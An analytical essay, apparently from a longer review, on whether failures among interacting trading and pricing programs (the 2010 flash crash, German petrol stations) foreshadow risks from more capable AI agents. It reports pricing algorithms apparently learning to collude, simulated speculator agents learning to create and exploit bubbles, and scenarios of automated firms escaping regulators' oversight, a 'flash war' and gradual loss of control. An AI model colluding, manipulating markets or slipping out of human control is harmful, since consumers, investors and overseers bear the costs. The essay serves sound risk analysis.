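Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents on registered brokerages, including their "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". The simulations support both concerns as possibilities but give no estimate of how likely a meltdown is.

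Anand and colleagues draw three lessons for policy, which Mint summarised. Regulators should know which kinds of AI trading firms use, since different kinds fail in different ways. Safeguards need to work at the speed and scale of AI agents. Investors need to understand what they hand over when they let an agent manage their money. The first lesson follows most directly from the experiments, because a supervisor who knew only that a fund's investors used "AI" could not tell whether to expect all of them to run or only some. The working paper states that it does not represent the European Central Bank's views.

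International guidance is less specific. In 2025 the International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, extended its work on AI to agents. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, it identified gaps in how firms govern such systems but proposed no controls that a firm could implement.

Some trading programs already use reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, and that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them. Carrying out an order well is a narrower task than choosing when to bet on a price, so the approval does not mean that the programs behave like the simulated speculators.

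Language-model agents have reached ordinary investors. Robinhood, an American brokerage, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, though this figure does not show how much money the agents control or how often they trade. None of the seven academic designs with published code includes code for sending orders to an exchange, though the most widely used design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. None enforces a loss limit outside the language model either, so anyone who connected one to a brokerage account would have to add that protection.

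Evidence on firms' controls is patchy. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked a way to shut down AI models or a procedure for reporting their failures. The survey is by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. Aldridge and Krawciw found that 88% of the finance professionals they polled knew of no working governance process for AI agents at their firm, but the respondents volunteered on LinkedIn. Aldridge and Krawciw also checked regulatory filings, which provide stronger evidence. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

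## From market episodes to the risks of more capable AI

Writers on AI safety usually cite the 2010 crash and the German petrol stations to make a point about AI in general. They expect AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owners with little supervision, to interact on power grids, on roads and in military planning as well as in markets. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' publications, also uses the crash as an example of harm from interacting programs. It classes none of the companies' papers as mainly about such interactions, but adds that this understates the companies' interest.

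### From simple programs to capable agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest version of the argument. It defines "miscoordination" as agents failing to work together despite sharing a goal, "conflict" as agents with different goals reaching a Pareto-inferior outcome, and "collusion" as agents cooperating where people want them to compete. Hammond and his co-authors believe collusion happened at the German petrol stations. They use the 2010 crash to illustrate a feedback loop, in which agents' actions change the conditions that the same agents respond to next.

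Hammond and colleagues expect algorithmic collusion and flash crashes to become bigger problems. Firms have strong financial reasons to set prices with more advanced, adaptive systems, and competition pushes traders towards programs that act too fast for people to supervise. Ensuring that each agent does what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent these problems, because owners' interests can clash and errors that are tolerable in one agent can add up across many.

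*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025), an early concept paper, makes a similar case about programs that interact without their owners knowing what else is running. One of its examples is a future electricity grid on which suppliers switch on customers' car chargers and appliances at night, when demand is lowest. If every supplier picks the same moment, the surge could destabilise the grid.

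Suppose the grid can absorb a sudden rise of 5 gigawatts at 2 a.m., and ten suppliers each switch on 1 gigawatt of devices then. Each addition is safe by itself, but together they total 10 gigawatts. If one supplier chose another time, the rise would still be 9 gigawatts, which is still too much. This hypothetical case meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test more clearly than a market with two sellers, where a single firm can bring prices down.

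The general argument has four steps:

1. Simple automated agents have interacted in ways that harmed people, though nobody intended the harm.
2. More capable agents will be more numerous, act faster and do more kinds of work.
3. Interactions among these agents will be at least as dangerous as interactions among the simple ones.
4. We should therefore expect comparable or larger harms, even if each agent works as designed.

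People disagree about what the market cases show and whether the danger carries over to more capable agents, but few dispute that AI agents are spreading.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Andrew Critch made a broader claim in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process heads towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps, and it recovers from disturbances. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, argues in a comment (as tkgilbert) that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms do.

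In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management because companies without it will fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, goods become very cheap, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. Critch then changes who does what, for example by automating engineers before managers, and the story ends the same way. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one system or company would not be enough, because the pressure to compete would push others along the same path.

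The 2010 crash fits part of Critch's idea, though his post does not rely on it. Sixteen accounts did most of the fast trading, and replacing one of them with another firm's account running a similar program would probably have changed little. But the market did not keep returning to the crash the way the walkers return to their route.

In Brown and MacKay's model of pricing software, each firm earns more when it updates prices at a different speed from its rival, so one firm stays slow and competition does not push both towards the fastest software. Critch's story of pressure to automate is more plausible where automation cuts costs, since a firm with higher costs gains no similar advantage from staying behind.

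Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken a society until one event triggers a catastrophe. Chin makes the comparison because traders had spent years automating before the market fell within minutes, but acknowledges that the crash cost no lives and did not reduce human autonomy.

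The 2010 flash crash supports only part of Chin's scenario. AI did not take over people's work until they could no longer afford basic necessities, as it does in that scenario. People also kept control of the market. Staff at trading firms decided whether to restart their systems, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

Kilian's three categories help separate the causes of the crash. Competition for speed was a structural cause, the fund company's selling rule was a cause within one system, and the loop between selling and volume was a harmful feedback loop. Kilian also argues that AI may erode trust, shift power and weaken people's ability to make decisions, but a half-hour crash is little evidence for such changes.

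### Programs that did not learn

The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash followed fixed rules, but an agent that could recognise it was selling into a falling market might have stopped.

On the other hand, programs that change with experience are harder to check than fixed rules. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which several learning programs never settle into stable behaviour, and chaos becomes the norm as the number of programs grows. Chaos here means that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. As of 2025, they knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems. In simulations, though, learning has introduced other errors. For example, Q-learning programs withdrew from a sound investment fund after a few unlucky results. The crash is therefore a poor guide to how learning agents would fail, but it shows that a group of programs can fail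 without learning.

The German case has the opposite weakness. The pricing software may have learned, but researchers do not know which programs the stations used. Hammond and colleagues write that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The rise in margins they cite is well supported, but their claim about what the programs learned is stronger than the evidence supports.

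Some other examples fit the argument badly. Chiodo and Müller partly blame the 2010 crash on a trader who placed fake orders, although the order-book evidence makes it highly unlikely that he caused it. They also include Knight Capital's loss, which was an accident at a single firm.

### What markets could undo

The crash briefly erased almost $1 trillion of share value. Prices recovered within half an hour, so shareholders who did not trade had no lasting losses. Some investors did lose money, but the $1 trillion figure does not measure the cost of the crash.

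High fuel prices in Germany did not reverse in this way, and nobody refunded the drivers who paid them, so the objection that markets recover applies only to crashes.

It also depends on market errors being reversible. A share price can return to its old level because the company is unharmed, and an exchange can cancel a trade because it has a record of it. A road collision or a missile launch can't be reversed. In a second story, which Critch calls a "flash war", two countries set up systems to retaliate automatically against an attack, and a malfunction in one of them starts a war that kills everyone. Critch notes that more reliable detectors would make this less likely, but that the policy of answering threats with threats is also a cause. One event can therefore be both an accident and a structural failure.

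Higher stakes in other settings are not evidence that the same failure would happen there. The feedback loop in the 2010 flash crash depended on conditions peculiar to trading, where anyone can sell within milliseconds and each sale moves the price that others react to. The crash is a warning for settings with similar connections, but researchers have to establish case by case whether a setting has them.

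*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an opinion piece on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes one possible chain of failures in a fictional disaster set in July 2028. A bug at an internet company causes other firms' agents to move their work to rival cloud providers, whose agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own servers, which use more electricity, so agents at the power utilities order blackouts. Connected cars then stop in the road and block ambulances. Each agent does roughly what its owner wanted. The 2010 crash is weak evidence for such a disaster because it spread only from futures to shares and funds, whereas the fictional chain crosses several industries.

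### Safeguards that other settings may lack

Financial markets were unusually well prepared for a failure. The Chicago exchange could stop every E-mini trader at once, regulators could demand records, and investigators could reconstruct the crash second by second. AI agents that deal with one another across the internet may have no common operator that can do these things. Chiodo and Müller point out that there is no comprehensive register of the algorithms in use, and they propose registers for the riskiest systems, licences for developers, and automatic shutoffs.

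Those settings lack such safeguards, so the market cases are a stronger warning for them. But some other industries are well protected. Chiodo and Müller mention nuclear power plants, where an automatic system drops rods into the reactor to dampen a runaway reaction before any person could respond. How much the warning applies therefore depends on the industry.

Speed matters most where people are the last safeguard. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the two Amazon booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million within five seconds. The example illustrates how a feedback loop can escalate before a human supervisor has time to step in, although the high price would do no harm if no one bought the book.

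Chiodo and Müller also argue that a dangerous interaction ends if just one participant has an effective shutoff. This was true of the booksellers, since the price stopped climbing once one of them turned off its program. But when American shares crashed in 2010, firms' systems paused to protect themselves, which left other people's orders without buyers. A shutoff helps when an agent's activity is causing the harm, but it can make things worse when others depend on the agent. People would depend on an AI agent that managed hospital supplies or balanced a power grid, so it would need a safe way to keep working, or a replacement, as well as an off switch.

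The opinion piece on Schneier's website criticized governments for barely discussing such risks. Australia's industry department has since funded the Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

### Cases chosen because they went wrong

A collection of failures does not show how often agents interact without harm. People remember 6 May 2010 because the market crashed that day. Hammond and colleagues set out to describe risks, and they state that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems.

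Studies that did not start from a failure found mixed effects, less harmful than the famous cases alone would suggest. Rental software lowered rents during a recession, and high-frequency traders usually helped absorb extreme moves in single shares. German petrol stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their average margins after adopting pricing software.

The argument can still hold despite this objection if agents run so many markets that failures rare in any one of them become frequent overall. If one in 500 agent-run markets has a serious episode each year, 20 such markets would average one episode every 25 years, and 2,000 would average four a year. This calculation depends on the assumed rate, and nobody has measured one that would hold across industries. The rate may also fall as people learn from failures.

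The documented cases may also leave out harms that are harder to observe. Economists could study the German stations because a law made every price public, and the crash because exchanges keep detailed records. Similar failures among agents that negotiate private contracts might leave no evidence that outsiders could examine.

### More agents, similar agents and better agents

N programs can form N × (N − 1)/2 pairs. Chiodo and Müller infer that 50 times as many programs would mean about 2,500 times as many interactions, though they add that not all of these would raise the risk equally.

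Having more agents should reduce some harms. Collusion is generally harder among many sellers, and it weakened in Calvano and colleagues' simulations as they added firms. Crashes depend more on how many traders act alike at the same time. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 identical agents deepened the crash.

How similar the agents are may therefore matter more than how many there are. Hammond and colleagues warn that a few of the most advanced models could make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, which would then respond to the same signals in the same way. Lee's simulated market with one seller from each of four model families was nearly competitive, which is modest evidence that variety among models helps.

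More capable agents may also make fewer coordination mistakes. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. With each car following its own rules, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

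The difference depends on whether an agent can do better for its owner by changing its own behaviour. An electricity supplier that foresees the 2 a.m. surge gains by choosing another time, so better forecasting should spread the load. But a seller whose rival will punish a price cut gains nothing by cutting, and a market maker may be safer if it withdraws during a crash. More capable agents should correct shared mistakes, but they may also make harmful equilibria more stable.

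The experiments fit this distinction only loosely. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that more sophisticated pricing programs returned to competitive prices. Among Tran and Yu's untrained agents, only GPT-5.2 made price cuts unprofitable, yet its prices were not reliably high. In Dou and colleagues' work, speculators that could plan ahead learned to create bubbles and exploit them. The claim that interactions among capable agents will be at least as dangerous is therefore too broad. It is plausible for harms that profit the agents' owners, but doubtful for harms the owners would pay to avoid.

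### Structure or negligence

"Structural risk" may be a euphemism for negligence by several firms at once if the people who deployed a program should have known better. Krueger (2023) raises a similar objection in a forum debate about how to describe catastrophic risks from AI. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that the word "accident" excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger, while "misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Krueger expects negligent deployment by default when a technology can harm outsiders and no regulation prevents it.

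Krueger considers most existential risk from AI structural and compares it to climate change. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety paper, replied that the word "structural" removes blame more than "accident" does. He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas calling a problem structural suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing them to be less careful.

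The market cases partly support the negligence objection. The fund company's program ignored price and time, market makers posted stub quotes, and some vendors sold pricing software as a way to avoid price wars. Holding these firms to a higher standard would probably have reduced the harm.

But some of the harm in the 2010 flash crash came from firms that stopped trading because they suspected their data were wrong. That was a reasonable precaution, and punishing carelessness would not have kept them in the market. Petrol prices can also be high without carelessness, since a station owner can install lawful pricing software, follow the vendor's instructions and earn more. Both cases resulted partly from negligence, but much of the rest was due to incentives.

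What counts as negligence also changes as documented failures make later ones easier to foresee. In early 2010, few fund managers would have expected a program that follows trading volume to help empty a market of buyers. Wang and Saxena examined published trading agents and found that none enforces a loss limit outside the model. A firm that gave one of these agents a large account today could hardly claim that nobody had warned it.

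Blame does not always lead to compensation. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on someone having failed to take reasonable care, and that courts have decided few cases about what developers and users should expect from AI agents. Where several firms are at fault, joint and several liability can let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of them, but it does not help when every firm took reasonable care.
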